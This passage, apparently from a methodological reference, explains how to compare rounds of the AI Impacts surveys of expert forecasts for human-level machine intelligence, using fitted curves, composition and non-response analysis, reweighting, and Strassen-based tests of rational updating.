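Because the fixed-years questions about HLMI count from the date of the survey, two rounds cover the same calendar date only if they are ten, twenty or thirty years apart. No two rounds so far have had such a gap, so the analyst has to read the probabilities for a shared date from fitted curves.

Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the average probability of HLMI by 2047 rose to 50% from somewhere between 10% and 50%. The likely shape of the 2022 curve, which reached 10% in 2029 and 50% in 2060, narrows that range:

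1. Curves of this kind usually flatten as they climb. If the 2022 curve did so after 2029, it lay above the straight line joining its two known points. That line is at 33% in 2047, so the rise was at most 17 points.
2. A gamma curve that starts in 2022 and passes through both points has a shape of about 1.15 and a scale of about 45 years. It gives 35% by 2047. A log-normal curve, another common choice for waiting times, gives 38%.

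The average probability of HLMI by 2047 therefore rose by about 12 to 15 points. This estimate uses two published points per round, and the real average of several hundred curves may not follow any simple formula.

Adamczewski gives two more points on the 2023 HLMI curve, 20% by 2031 and 80% by 2110, which we can use to check the method. A gamma curve through the published 10% and 50% dates matches the first point but gives about 93% by 2110, which is much too high. Curves fitted this way are reliable only between the known points.

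The table below repeats the calculation for other dates and adds the 2016 round. Figures marked "about" come from fitted curves or from interpolating between published points, and the rest are published.

| HLMI by the end of | 2016 round | 2022 round | 2023 round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | about 15% | 10% | about 15% |
| 2047 | about 36% | about 35% | 50% |
| 2060 | about 49% | 50% | about 61% |

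The headline date moved earlier between 2016 and 2022, but the probability of HLMI by 2029 fell by about five points, and the probability by 2047 was nearly unchanged. The published 10% date also moved later, from 2025 to 2029. Only the 2023 round raised the probability at all three dates. The published 50% date for December 2024 is 2042. The 2023 curve gives about 43% by that year, so the probability rose by about seven points if AI Impacts analysed the two rounds alike. The probability by a fixed date, which is what matters for the test, therefore changed little or fell in the first interval, rose a lot in the second, and rose less in the third. This pattern is less regular than that of the headline date, which moved earlier all three times.

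An analyst who wants exact figures can use the individual answers. Grace and colleagues have released the anonymised data, and Adamczewski's code is open source. The analyst would turn each respondent's curve into one probability for the end of 2047, average these within each framing, and then average the two framings with equal weight. She should count the years from the day each respondent answered. The 2022 round ran from June to August and the 2023 round in October, so treating them as exactly one year apart misses about a quarter of a year.

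### When biases cancel

A measured probability is the respondents' real average plus any bias from the survey. The measured change between two rounds is therefore the real change plus the difference between the two biases. If the survey overstates the probability by ten points in both rounds, the error cancels out of the change. The 40-year question, the choice of gamma curves and the later timelines that fixed-years questions produce can therefore all be tolerable in a comparison over time, even though each distorts the level of the forecast.

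Whether a bias is constant can depend on the unit. Suppose the fixed-years framing always doubles the forecast time until HLMI, as it did in 2023. If the fixed-probabilities group moves from 30 years to 20, the fixed-years group moves from 60 to 40. The ratio between the groups stays the same, but one forecast falls by 10 years and the other by 20, so the measured change in years depends on the framing.

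The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts has varied too much across rounds to be assumed constant. Measured between the 50% dates, it was 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. Measured in probability by 2047, it changed less and widened, from roughly 27 points in 2022 to roughly 33 in 2023. Much of the apparent narrowing in years between those two rounds comes from the flatness of the FAOL curve, but the six-point widening is still comparable to the whole HLMI revision between 2023 and 2024. Respondents may have revised their views on tasks and occupations differently, or they may have read one of the questions differently after a year of using chatbots. The survey cannot separate these explanations.

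Biases also stop being constant when answers approach a limit. More than a quarter of the 2023 fixed-years respondents gave a probability of 100% for automating retail sales by 2073. They cannot go any higher, so a framing effect that once added or removed ten points must shrink.

Some respondents may have a habitual answer to questions about the distant future, such as "twenty years" for an even chance, whatever year they are asked. Their implied date would move one year later with every year that passes, and their probability for any fixed calendar date would fall. If a steady share of respondents answered this way, the surveys would understate how far the others had moved towards earlier dates. The remedy is to ask about named calendar years, while a random part of the sample still answers the old questions so that the series continues.

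## Separate changed minds from changed respondents

After allowing for differences in wording, cleaning and dates, the average probability of HLMI by 2047 rose by about 12 to 15 points between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Part of that rise could be a composition effect, meaning a change in who responded. An analyst can measure this by sorting respondents into groups and calculating how much of the rise comes from changes in each group's share of the sample.

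### Two parts of a change

Suppose every respondent belongs to one group, such as the region where she took her first degree. For group g, let w₁ be its share of the respondents in the earlier round and p₁ the average probability its members give. Let w₂ and p₂ be the same quantities in the later round. The survey average in each round is the sum of w × p over all the groups, and the change in that average splits exactly into two sums:

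change in average = Σ w̄ (p₂ − p₁) + Σ p̄ (w₂ − w₁)

Σ means "add up over all groups", w̄ is the mean of a group's two shares, and p̄ is the mean of its two average probabilities. The left sum is the within-group part, the change that would have happened if the groups had kept the same sizes. The right sum is the composition part, which comes from the groups changing size.

The numbers below are invented, but the total is close to the rise between 2022 and 2023.

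| Where respondents took their first degree | Share, earlier round | Probability, earlier round | Share, later round | Probability, later round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 40% | 42% | 50% | 55% |
| Elsewhere | 60% | 32% | 50% | 45% |
| Everyone | 100% | 36% | 100% | 50% |

The average rises by 14 points. Each group rises by 13 points, so the within-group part is 0.45 × 13 + 0.55 × 13 = 13. The composition part is 0.10 × 48.5 − 0.10 × 38.5 = 1. The ten-point increase in the Asian share adds only one point to the average because the two groups are ten points apart.

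The 13 points in the within-group part could still come either from people revising their forecasts or from different people in each region replying the second time. The analyst could split the regions further by career stage or employer, which would move any composition effect this uncovered into the composition part. Composition effects that remain hidden could raise or lower the within-group part, so people may have revised by more or less than 13 points. The within-group part consists purely of revisions only when each person is her own group, which requires a panel that surveys the same people both times.

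### When forecasters come and go

Economists met this problem in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running quarterly survey of people who forecast the American economy. The survey tracks individual forecasters, but some leave, others join, and the published average covers whoever answered that quarter. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009), in *Assessing the Temporal Variation of Macroeconomic Forecasts*, documented these changes in membership and warned that the usual practice of studying the average over time mixes changes in forecasters' expectations with changes in who answered.

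The average can even move in the opposite direction from the forecasts of everyone who stayed. Suppose three forecasters expect inflation of 2%, 3% and 4%, for an average of 3%. The one at 2% leaves, the other two lower their forecasts to 2.8% and 3.8%, and a newcomer forecasts 6%. The average rises to 4.2%.

Engelberg, Manski and Williams recommend studying each forecaster's own series of predictions. For analysts who still want an average, the journal version of their paper, *Assessing the temporal variation of macroeconomic forecasts* (2011), recommends averaging over a group whose membership stays fixed. Neither is possible with the published AI Impacts data.

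The 2011 paper's warning applies when analysts don't know how people come to be in the panel. It applies only partly to the AI Impacts surveys, because AI Impacts invites researchers by a published rule, though it doesn't know what determines who replies. Its samples are also large enough that a few unusual newcomers hardly matter. A composition effect of several points would need a systematic change in the kind of researcher who answers.

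### Six venues instead of two

The most visible change of that kind happened in 2023. For the 2022 round, AI Impacts wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. For the 2023 round, it wrote to everyone it could find who had published at any of six venues in 2022. This was more than three times as many people.

According to the journal version of the paper by Grace and colleagues, 58% of the 2023 respondents had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two original venues. If the four new venues explained the whole rise, researchers at the original venues would still be at about 36% for HLMI by 2047, as in 2022, and those from the new venues would have to average 69% to bring the overall figure up to 50%. That is a gap of 33 points, but Grace and colleagues found that the two groups had similar opinions, so the new venues cannot be the main cause.

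Answers described as "similar" could still differ enough to shift the average. If respondents from the new venues answered five points higher than the others, adding them would have raised the average by about two points (0.42 × 5). The preprint's check is also less sensitive than it looks, because it compares the NeurIPS and ICML respondents with the full sample, and they make up more than half of that sample. A ten-point gap between old and new venues would appear as a gap of about four points. The journal version avoids this problem by also comparing the old and new venues directly.

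All of these comparisons use people who answered in October 2023. They are good evidence that researchers at AAAI or IJCAI thought much like those at NeurIPS that autumn, but they cannot show that the NeurIPS authors who replied in 2023 were the same sort of people as those who replied in 2022.

### Newcomers, payment and fewer replies

Grace and colleagues asked the 2023 respondents how long they had worked in their main area of AI. The median answer was five years, so the typical respondent started in that area around 2018, two years after the first survey. Much of the pool of researchers must have changed between the 2016 and 2022 rounds, even though AI Impacts invited authors from the same two conferences. The HLMI date moved by only one year in that time, but veterans could have moved their forecasts earlier while newcomers arrived with later ones, or the reverse.

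The 2023 data count somewhat against this, because time in the field had no significant effect on HLMI forecasts that year. Newcomers also cannot explain much of the sudden rise between 2022 and 2023. The 2023 round invited people who had published in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that November, so hardly any of them can have entered the field because of it. The December 2024 round invited people who published in 2023, and it could include some who did.

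Payment may also have changed who answered. At the start of the 2023 round, AI Impacts offered $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, to 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts then offered the money to everyone. Researchers who care a great deal about the future of AI may fill in a 16-minute questionnaire for free, while $50 may also attract those who are less interested. If the more interested researchers expect HLMI sooner, payment would make the average date later, but the 2023 average moved earlier. The offer may also have appealed less in countries where respondents could only give the money to charity.

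If AI Impacts assigned the two pilot groups at random, comparing them could serve as a weak experiment on this question. Each group had about 1,000 addresses, so at a 15% response rate about 90 people in each would have answered the HLMI question. If individual answers typically lie 30 points from the average, the comparison could easily miss a difference of up to nine points.

The response rate was 17% in 2022, 15% in 2023 and about 10% in December 2024. Part of the last drop may come from a difference in how the rates were calculated. The 15% excludes 1,607 addresses that bounced, while the 10% that Portfolio reports for 2024 is a share of all the addresses AI Impacts wrote to. As a share of all 20,066 addresses, the 2023 rate was 14%.

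Losing respondents biases the average only if they would have answered differently. Suppose a third of the people expected to reply in 2024, based on the 2023 response rate, did not, and that they would have given HLMI by 2042 a probability ten points lower than those who did. Their absence would raise the average by a little over three points, nearly half of the roughly seven-point rise between 2023 and 2024. Under the same ten-point assumption, the drop in the response rate from 17% to 15% accounts for only about one point of the 2022 to 2023 rise. Lost respondents could therefore explain a much larger share of the latest rise than of the bigger one before it.

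### How much one trait can explain

Of the traits AI Impacts has measured, the region of a respondent's undergraduate degree has the clearest link to timelines. In 2023, respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. They also gave significantly earlier dates than respondents with North American degrees in all three rounds from 2016 to 2023.

If nobody changed their mind, a ten-point rise in the share of Asian graduates would move the HLMI date by about 0.10 × 11 = 1.1 years. The date moved by 13 years. Even going from a sample with no Asian graduates to one made up entirely of them would move it by only 11 years. These figures are approximate because the aggregate date is not a simple average of the groups' dates, but a more exact calculation would not close the gap between 1.1 and 13 years.

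Other measured traits have less effect. Grace and colleagues found no significant relationship between HLMI forecasts and respondents' citation counts. If five unrelated traits were each as strongly linked to timelines as region, and each shifted by ten points in the same direction, together they would move the date by about five and a half years. This argument works only for measured traits. Respondents may differ in how much they use chatbots or how impressed they are by them, and a change in that mix would not show up in any demographic table.

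### Hold the population constant

One remedy is to compare only NeurIPS and ICML authors, since both rounds surveyed people from these conferences. This loses little precision, because about 1,000 of the 1,714 HLMI answers from 2023 would remain, more than twice the 461 from 2022. But the two groups could still differ, because the people publishing at a conference can change considerably in a few years.

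Reweighting corrects for groups whose share of respondents has changed. In the invented table above, the analyst would count each Asian graduate in the later round as 0.8 of a person (40% divided by 50%) and everyone else as 1.2. The later average becomes 49%, and the rise shrinks from 14 points to 13.

She must decide which mix of respondents to aim for. Weighting the later round to match the earlier one tests whether comparable people gave different answers. Weighting each round to match everyone AI Impacts invited comes closer to what the field thinks. In 2023, for example, people in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher. If Asian graduates made up 40% of the respondents, they would have been about 48% of those invited, and correcting for this would move the HLMI date just under a year earlier.

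Weights can only correct for traits the survey recorded in each round. They also rest on the assumption that, within a group, people who replied resemble people who did not. When a group has few respondents, large weights let a handful of answers dominate the average.

A third method follows groups that people cannot move between, such as birth cohorts. The economist Angus Deaton proposed it in 1985 for household surveys that interview new families each year. Researchers cannot follow a particular household in such data, but they can compare the average for people born between 1950 and 1954 in one survey with the average for the same cohort in the next. The series of averages is called a pseudo-panel. The natural way to group AI researchers is by the year they entered the field. Someone who reported five years' experience in 2023 belongs with someone who reported four years' experience in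 2022, because both started in 2018.

If respondents are grouped by the year they started, newcomers form new cohorts and don't change the older ones. The analyst could check whether researchers who started between 2010 and 2014 became more confident that HLMI would arrive by 2047, and whether their confidence rose as much as everyone else's. If every cohort rose by 12 to 15 points, an influx of newcomers could not explain the increase.

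The AI Impacts samples are just large enough to measure changes within cohorts. Suppose the analyst divides respondents into five equal cohorts and individual answers typically lie 30 points from their cohort's average. Each cohort then has about 92 HLMI answers from 2022 and 343 from 2023, so the margin of error on its change is about seven points either way, and a rise of 12 to 15 points would be detectable. Between 2016 and 2022 the margin would be about ten points, too wide to detect the small shifts that the published dates suggest.

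Deaton also showed how to allow for sampling error in the cohort averages, which is necessary when testing for predictable updating. A cohort whose 2022 average was too high by chance will tend to have a lower one in 2023. This looks like forecasters overshooting and then correcting themselves, even if none of them changed their mind.

The membership of an entry cohort also changes. People leave research or move to companies that publish little, and if their views differ from those of the rest of the cohort, the cohort's average shifts. Panels lose members too, but the analyst knows who left and what they last said. The survey's experience question is about the area of AI in which the respondent has worked longest, so a researcher who changes areas may later report a different starting year and be placed in a different cohort.

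### What a response rate of 10 to 15% guarantees

All these methods start from the people who replied. To find out how much their answers guarantee about everyone invited, let r be the response rate, m the respondents' average probability and n the average among those who never replied:

average of everyone invited = r × m + (1 − r) × n

Nobody knows n, but a probability must lie between 0% and 100%. Putting those two extremes into the formula gives the worst-case bounds.

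| Round and event | Response rate | Respondents' average | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, HLMI by 2047 | 17% | about 36% | 6% | 89% |
| 2023, HLMI by 2047 | 15% | 50% | 7.5% | 92.5% |
| 2024, HLMI by 2042 | 10% | 50% | 5% | 95% |

Without further assumptions, the surveys barely constrain the average view of the researchers AI Impacts contacted, and they constrain the change between rounds even less. Between 2022 and 2023, the change in the average probability given to HLMI by 2047 could have been anything from a fall of 82 percentage points to a rise of 86.

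These extremes are absurd because they require every non-respondent to be certain one way or the other. A more realistic worry is that non-respondents did not change their forecasts. If their average had matched the respondents' 36% in 2022 and stayed there while the respondents' rose to 50%, the true average would have risen by only about two points. But the two groups would then have had to start out alike and move 14 points apart in fourteen months, despite seeing the same news.

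If the gap between respondents and non-respondents, whatever its size, changed by no more than five points between the rounds, the measured rise is wrong by at most a little over four points. A measured rise of 14 points would then mean a true rise of between about 10 and 18. The case for a real change in the field's opinion therefore depends on response bias being roughly stable, which is a weaker assumption than no response bias.

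### The evidence on who answers

In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methodology, Grace responds to the criticism that concerned researchers answer more often and inflate the results. She points out that the 2023 invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and that 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. Anyone put off by questions about human extinction would have had to leave before seeing most of them. In 2022, AI Impacts also tried invitations with different combinations of logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for warning about AI. Response rates before reminders were 8 to 9% for every combination, though Grace notes that this was not a careful experiment.

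Her strongest argument concerns researchers who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken part out of alarm, yet their median probability of human extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. This is good evidence about the extinction result but weaker evidence about timelines, because the HLMI forecast comes from an average, which every enthusiast who joins the sample affects, while a few enthusiasts hardly move a median.

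Even so, enthusiasts alone could not explain the 2023 rise. Only 7.6% of that year's respondents said they had thought a great deal about when HLMI would arrive. Even if the 2022 sample had included no such people, and those in the 2023 sample gave HLMI by 2047 a probability 40 points higher than everyone else did, their arrival would have raised the average by only about three points.

AI Impacts also used public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents from its 2023 survey. Women were 66% as likely to respond as the average researcher, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. Most of the traits it checked had little connection with HLMI forecasts, which limits the bias from these differences, but the non-respondents' own forecasts are unknown.

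The share of respondents who finished the questionnaire did change, from 73% in 2022 to 95% in 2023. Answers to the later questions in 2022 therefore came from a more persistent group, so comparisons between rounds need more caution on those questions than on the early ones.

Grace accepts that non-response bias is hard to eliminate. In 2024, AI Impacts gave people a link for explaining why they did not want to take part. Of the nearly 20,000 people invited, only 12 gave a reason, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50 and measuring the effect. If that raised the response rate among a random subset to 40% and their forecasts matched everyone else's, it would be much better evidence that the bias is small than any demographic comparison. AI Impacts could repeat the test in each round to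 see whether the bias was changing.

Offering payment cannot bring in people who are not on the invitation list. Portfolio reports that the survey team thinks researchers at frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, are probably under-represented in the 2024 round because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. In 2023, invited industry researchers were also only 61% as likely as average to respond.

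If staff at these companies expect HLMI sooner than academics do, which is plausible but untested in these surveys, their departure from the sample makes the later rounds look too cautious. If their share of the sample fell from 10% to 5% and their probabilities were 30 points higher than everyone else's, the average would drop by 1.5 points without anyone changing their mind, so the measured rise from 2023 to 2024 would understate the true one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns of a bias in the other direction, since researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential may be over-represented in expert surveys. A constant over-representation would cancel out when comparing rounds, but a steady loss of company researchers would distort the measured change.

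## Test two rounds without linking the respondents

After cleaning and reweighting the answers, the analyst has two lists of probabilities for the same event, one from each round, but cannot tell who appears in both. Suppose that in each round half the respondents give HLMI by 2047 a 20% chance and the other half give it 60%. The lists would look the same whether nobody changed their mind or all the researchers at 20% moved to 60% and all those at 60% moved to 20%. Such a swap would be an extreme case of predictable updating, since anyone who knew a researcher's first forecast could have predicted her revision.

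If the population is unchanged, the difference between the two averages still gives the average revision, which is zero in this example. But the two histories differ in how revisions depended on people's initial forecasts, which the analyst does not know.

### What unlinked answers reveal

Two unlinked rounds can still set limits on how many people moved their forecasts across a given date. Suppose the share of researchers whose 50% date for HLMI falls before 2040 rises from 30% to 45% in an unchanged population. At most 30% of people can have been in that group in both rounds, so at least 15% must have moved their date from after 2040 to before it. That share could be as high as 45%, if everyone originally in the group moved their date past 2040. The data cannot narrow the range any further.

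The 15% is the minimum share of people whose forecasts crossed 2040. Many others may have moved their forecasts earlier without crossing it, for example from 2090 to 2060. This figure also leaves out sampling error. With 461 answers in one round and 1,714 in the next, as AI Impacts had for HLMI in 2022 and 2023, the error on the change is about five points either way, so a cautious analyst would put the minimum nearer 10%.

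Most people can revise their forecasts in the same direction even when all of them update rationally. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) considers Bayesian learners who collect more evidence when their early impressions are good. Those with a bad first impression stop looking and remain mildly pessimistic. Those with a good one keep looking, and some are disappointed while a few become much more optimistic. Most learners can therefore end up below the average they started from, although the mean of their beliefs stays the same, so a test of rational updating needs to account for the size of revisions as well as their direction.

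### Strassen's theorem

In 1965, Volker Strassen proved a result that shows when two lists could have come from rational revisions. In the modern terms of *Strassen's theorem for biased convex order* (2025), a martingale can lead from one distribution to another exactly when the two are in "convex order". For beliefs, this means that the later distribution must be a mean-preserving spread of the earlier one, with the same average and answers at least as dispersed. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* explains that it is called a mean-preserving spread because each value in the narrower distribution spreads out into several possible values that average back to it.

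Suppose half the researchers start at 30% and half at 50%, and in the next round half are at 20% and half at 60%. Rational revisions could have produced this change:

- Each researcher at 30% has a three-in-four chance of falling to 20% and a one-in-four chance of rising to 60%. Her expected future probability is 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 60 = 30%.
- Each researcher at 50% has a one-in-four chance of falling to 20% and a three-in-four chance of rising to 60%. Her expected future probability is 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 60 = 50%.

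If the chances play out in those proportions, half of all the researchers end up at each of the new values.

The reverse cannot happen. If the later answers are all 30% or 50%, a researcher who starts at 20% can only move up and one who starts at 60% can only move down, so both could have predicted the direction of their revisions.

When a round has more than two values, the analyst can use shortfalls to check for a mean-preserving spread. A belief's shortfall is the number of points it lies below a threshold, or zero if it is at or above the threshold. The later distribution is a mean-preserving spread of the earlier one if the two have the same average and, at every threshold, the average shortfall is at least as large in the later round.

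| Threshold | Average shortfall, beliefs of 30% and 50% | Average shortfall, beliefs of 20% and 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0 | 5 |
| 40% | 5 | 10 |
| 50% | 10 | 15 |
| 60% | 20 | 20 |

The right-hand column is never smaller than the left, so 30% and 50% can turn into 20% and 60%. The reverse change fails this condition at 30%, 40% and 50%.

Rational revisions also increase the variance of beliefs (the average squared distance from the mean) by exactly the average squared revision. In the example, the variance grows from 100 to 400, so a typical revision is the square root of 300, or about 17 points. If the standard deviation of researchers' answers rose from 28 points to 30 between two rounds, rational revisions would typically have been about 11 points. If the two distributions are identical, as in the opening example, the revisions were rational only if nobody changed their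 forecast.

*Martingale representations without finite or well-defined mean* (2026) notes that Strassen's original theorem applies to quantities with a finite average, then extends it to quantities without one. Probabilities always have a finite average, but arrival years may not.

### A test for unmatched earnings data

Economists often have one dataset on what people expected and another on what happened, with no way to match individuals across the two. *Rationalizing rational expectations* (D'Haultfoeuille, Gaillac and Maurel, 2021) turns Strassen's theorem into a statistical test for this situation and applies it to people's forecasts of their own earnings.

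Someone with rational expectations forecasts the average of what she might earn, given everything she knows. Her actual earnings are her forecast plus a surprise that averages zero. The surprises add spread without changing the average, so actual earnings should be a mean-preserving spread of expected earnings.

The hypothesis under test is that some pairing of the two datasets makes every forecast equal to the average outcome of the people who made it. D’Haultfoeuille and colleagues prove that such a pairing exists exactly when one equation and a set of inequalities hold:

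average of Y = average of ψ

average of max(0, y − Y) ≥ average of max(0, y − ψ), for every threshold y

Here Y is actual earnings, ψ (psi) is expected earnings, and the terms in the inequalities are the shortfalls from the table above. Econometricians call these conditions moment equalities and inequalities. They may fail slightly by chance in a finite sample, so the economists combine the violations into one number and take its largest value over a grid of 100 thresholds. They then resample the data thousands of times to see how large that value would be if the hypothesis were true.

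The inequalities detect errors that don't show up in the averages. In one example, 80% of people forecast rationally, 10% expect too much and 10% expect too little by the same amount, so the errors cancel and the averages agree. If surprises have a standard deviation of one unit, the full set of conditions fails once the errors reach 1.755 units. A simpler test, which requires only that outcomes have at least as large a variance as forecasts, would not detect the errors until they reached about 2.24 units.

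People also misreport their expectations. An economist with matched data might check whether people who said they expected $50,000 earned $50,000 on average. Random error in what people say makes that check fail even if their true expectations are rational. The unmatched test still works if the errors in reported expectations are less dispersed than the surprises and the errors in reported earnings combined. But errors in reported earnings can hide a real violation, because they make reported earnings more spread out.

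An aggregate shock, such as a recession, affects everyone's earnings at once and can make expectations wrong on average even if everyone forecast sensibly. D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues allow for a shock that adds the same amount to everyone's earnings or multiplies them by the same factor. They estimate the shock from the gap between average expected and average actual earnings and remove it, which leaves only the inequalities to test. If shocks can affect people in more complicated ways, no reasonable test could detect a violation. An earlier version of the paper, *Rationalizing Rational Expectations* (2020), proves that any continuous distribution of expectations over a bounded range then lies arbitrarily close to one that fits the rational hypothesis.

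The economists used the Survey of Consumer Expectations, which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York runs. In March and July 2015, working respondents forecast their annual earnings four months ahead, and the 1,565 forecasts averaged $50,592. In July and November 2015, respondents reported what they were earning, and the 1,428 answers averaged $52,354. Low p-values in the table below count against rational expectations, and the last column allows for a shock that multiplied everyone's earnings by the same factor.

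| Group | Gap between actual and expected earnings | p-value, averages only | p-value, variances | p-value, full test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 3.4% | 0.23 | 0.71 | below 0.001 |
| College degree | −0.1% | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.129 |
| No college degree | 9.3% | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.015 |
| Six months or less in the job | 10.5% | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.001 |
| More than six months in the job | 0.7% | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.074 |

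Comparing averages and variances across the whole sample gave no reason to doubt that people forecast rationally, but comparing the full distributions did. The evidence against rational forecasting was weaker for graduates and for people who had been in their jobs longer, which fits the idea that people learn to predict their own pay. All these results assume that respondents reported the average of what they expected, but some may have reported the figure they thought most likely.

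The method cannot apply directly to HLMI. Nobody yet knows whether HLMI will arrive by 2047, and the outcome will only be a yes or no. D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no outcomes, the inequalities hold automatically once the averages match, so the test only compares the average forecast with how often the event happened. With one event, we would learn very little from that comparison.

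### Putting later beliefs in place of outcomes

Later beliefs can take the place of outcomes. This adaptation is this reference's own, not a published method. A rational revision, like the gap between actual earnings and a rational forecast, is a surprise. The earlier round's probabilities therefore play the part of expected earnings, and the later round's play the part of actual earnings. The test has five steps:

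1. Read each respondent's probability of HLMI by the end of 2047 from her fitted curve.
2. Reweight the later round so that its mix of framings, regions and entry cohorts matches the earlier round's.
3. Compare the two averages.
4. At each threshold between 0% and 100%, compare the average shortfalls and note where the later one is smaller.
5. Resample the respondents in both rounds to find out how large the violations would be by chance.

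The second step has a precedent, because D’Haultfoeuille and colleagues extended their own test to reweighted data.

Suppose equal thirds of respondents are at 10%, 40% and 70% in the earlier round, and at 20%, 40% and 60% in the later one. Both averages are 40%, so the third step detects no change. But the average shortfall below a 40% threshold has dropped from 10 points to 6.7. Since all the later forecasts are between 20% and 60%, everyone who started at 10% must have risen and everyone who started at 70% must have fallen.

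*Rationalizing Rational Expectations?* (2018), a working paper from the same project, measures how serious a violation is by the smallest change to people's stated expectations that would make them fit the rational hypothesis. In the example, that means raising the answers of 10% to 20% and lowering those of 70% to 60%, an average change of 6.7 points per respondent.

Between 2016 and 2022, the average estimate for HLMI by 2047 hardly moved, so this test could add something by comparing the shapes of the two distributions. It might well be inconclusive, since those rounds had only 259 and 461 HLMI answers. In simulations by D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues, the original test always detected forecasts that were more than about twice as far from the average as they should have been, but it had 3,200 observations in each dataset. Between 2022 and 2023, the average rose so much that the forecasts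 already fail the comparison of averages. An analyst can learn little from the shapes for that interval without first allowing for news that reached everyone.

Random noise in people's answers matters differently here than in the earnings data. If it is unrelated to their beliefs and equally large in both rounds, it widens both distributions alike and does not make rational updaters fail. They can fail if the noise shrinks. AI Impacts began paying respondents in 2023, and they may have answered more carefully as a result. If the noise's standard deviation fell from 15 points to 10, its variance would drop by 125, and rational revisions smaller than about 11 points would fail the test. Newcomers with middling views would also narrow the later distribution, which is a good reason to run the test within entry cohorts.

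Rounding is easier to handle. The 2020 paper treats a rounded answer as a range, so an answer of 5% from someone who rounds to the nearest 5% may mean anything from 2.5% to 7.5%. Many survey respondents probably round to the nearest 10%, which would widen the ranges and make the test less likely to find a violation.

### Many forecasters and one event

The test is valid only if researchers revise their forecasts independently of one another. If each of 1,000 researchers at 30% has her own three-in-four chance of lowering her forecast to 20%, about 750 will do so, and the later round will show the proportions that rational updating predicts. If their revisions all depend on the same piece of news, either all 1,000 will lower their forecasts or none will, and neither result matches those proportions.

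Once the economists have removed the aggregate shock, independence between people is a reasonable approximation for earnings, because one person's promotion has little to do with a stranger's. It is a worse approximation for HLMI forecasts, because HLMI is a single worldwide event. Researchers read about the same models, and even those who learn from separate sources are learning about the same event.

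Arieli and Babichenko (2022), in *A Population's Feasible Posterior Beliefs*, show why separate sources are not enough. In their example, everyone starts at 50% for some event, and private information then moves each person to either 25% or 75%. Each person is equally likely to rise or fall, so her expected future probability is still 50%. But if the event is going to happen, people are more likely to receive evidence for it, so on average three in four end up at 75% and the average belief rises to 62.5%. If the event is not going to happen, the average falls to 37.5%.

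Nobody in this example has made a mistake. *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (2020) states the martingale property as an average over both possible outcomes, but an HLMI survey records how forecasts moved under only one of them. Across many unrelated events, some that happen and some that don't, the rises and falls in forecasts would cancel out.

Shared news can also make rational people's beliefs converge, which the test would wrongly count as a violation. Suppose all researchers start with a 40% probability for HLMI by 2047. Half of them read one report and half read another, and the reports are independent of each other given the truth. The first report raises its readers' probability to 60%, while the second lowers its readers' probability to 20%. The two groups then read each other's reports, and everyone moves to 36% by Bayes' rule. This is below the original 40% because the second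 report is slightly stronger evidence than the first.

Every researcher revised correctly. Those at 60% had thought there was a 58% chance that the other report would also be encouraging, which would have taken them to 77%, and a 42% chance that it would take them to 36%, so their expected future probability was 60%. But the survey would show answers of 20% and 60% in the first round and only 36% in the second. The average has fallen and the spread has dropped to zero, so both parts of the test fail.

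Asking about many events would help. Arieli and Babichenko's main theorem covers data that show how many people hold each belief but not who holds it, and it limits how those counts can vary across many occasions if people are rational. In their example, nine people each hold a belief of either 25% or 75%. The number holding 75% could be equally likely to take any value from zero to nine. It could not be equally likely to take any value from one to eight, with the group never unanimous, because the counts would then lie too close to the middle to justify those beliefs.

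AI Impacts has forecasts for many events, including the 32 tasks that its 2022 and 2023 rounds share. An analyst could apply the test to each task and see how often the forecasts fail. News about laundry-folding robots has little bearing on whether AI can build a payment site, so the tasks would provide some of the independence that HLMI lacks. A general advance such as a new language model would still shift many of the forecasts together, so the 32 tasks would amount to considerably fewer than 32 independent tests.

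### Passing the test and updating rationally

If two rounds pass the test, rational revisions could have produced them, but the respondents may have revised their answers in some other way. In the earlier example, answers of 30% and 50% changed to answers of 20% and 60%. Everyone at 30% might have dropped to 20% while everyone at 50% rose to 60%, perhaps because people tend to harden their opinions over time. Those revisions are completely predictable, but the test still passes because the answers in each round are the same as in the earlier example. The swap between 20% and 60% also passes, because identical distributions always do.

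The earnings test has the same gap. D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues point out that failing it shows expectations are not rational, but passing it does not show that they are. The survey version is weaker, because even a failure may come from shared news, a change in the sample or less noisy answers.

Unlinked answers can reveal more under stronger assumptions. *Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved* (Epstein and Patel, 2024) studies what a single round of beliefs about a yes-or-no event reveals about how people update. Epstein and Patel assume everyone started from the same known probability, and that the analyst can say which kinds of information people might have received. In their model, a person who underreacts sometimes keeps her starting belief when Bayes' rule would change it, and a person who overreacts changes her belief more often than she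 should.

Suppose everyone starts at 40%, and the analyst is confident that the news would have moved at least 70% of Bayesian updaters off that number. If only 49% of respondents have moved, they must on average have ignored the news at least 30% of the time, since 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49. Epstein and Patel prove that the data constrain only this average. A population in which some people underreact and others overreact by the same amount would look exactly like one in which everyone follows Bayes' rule.

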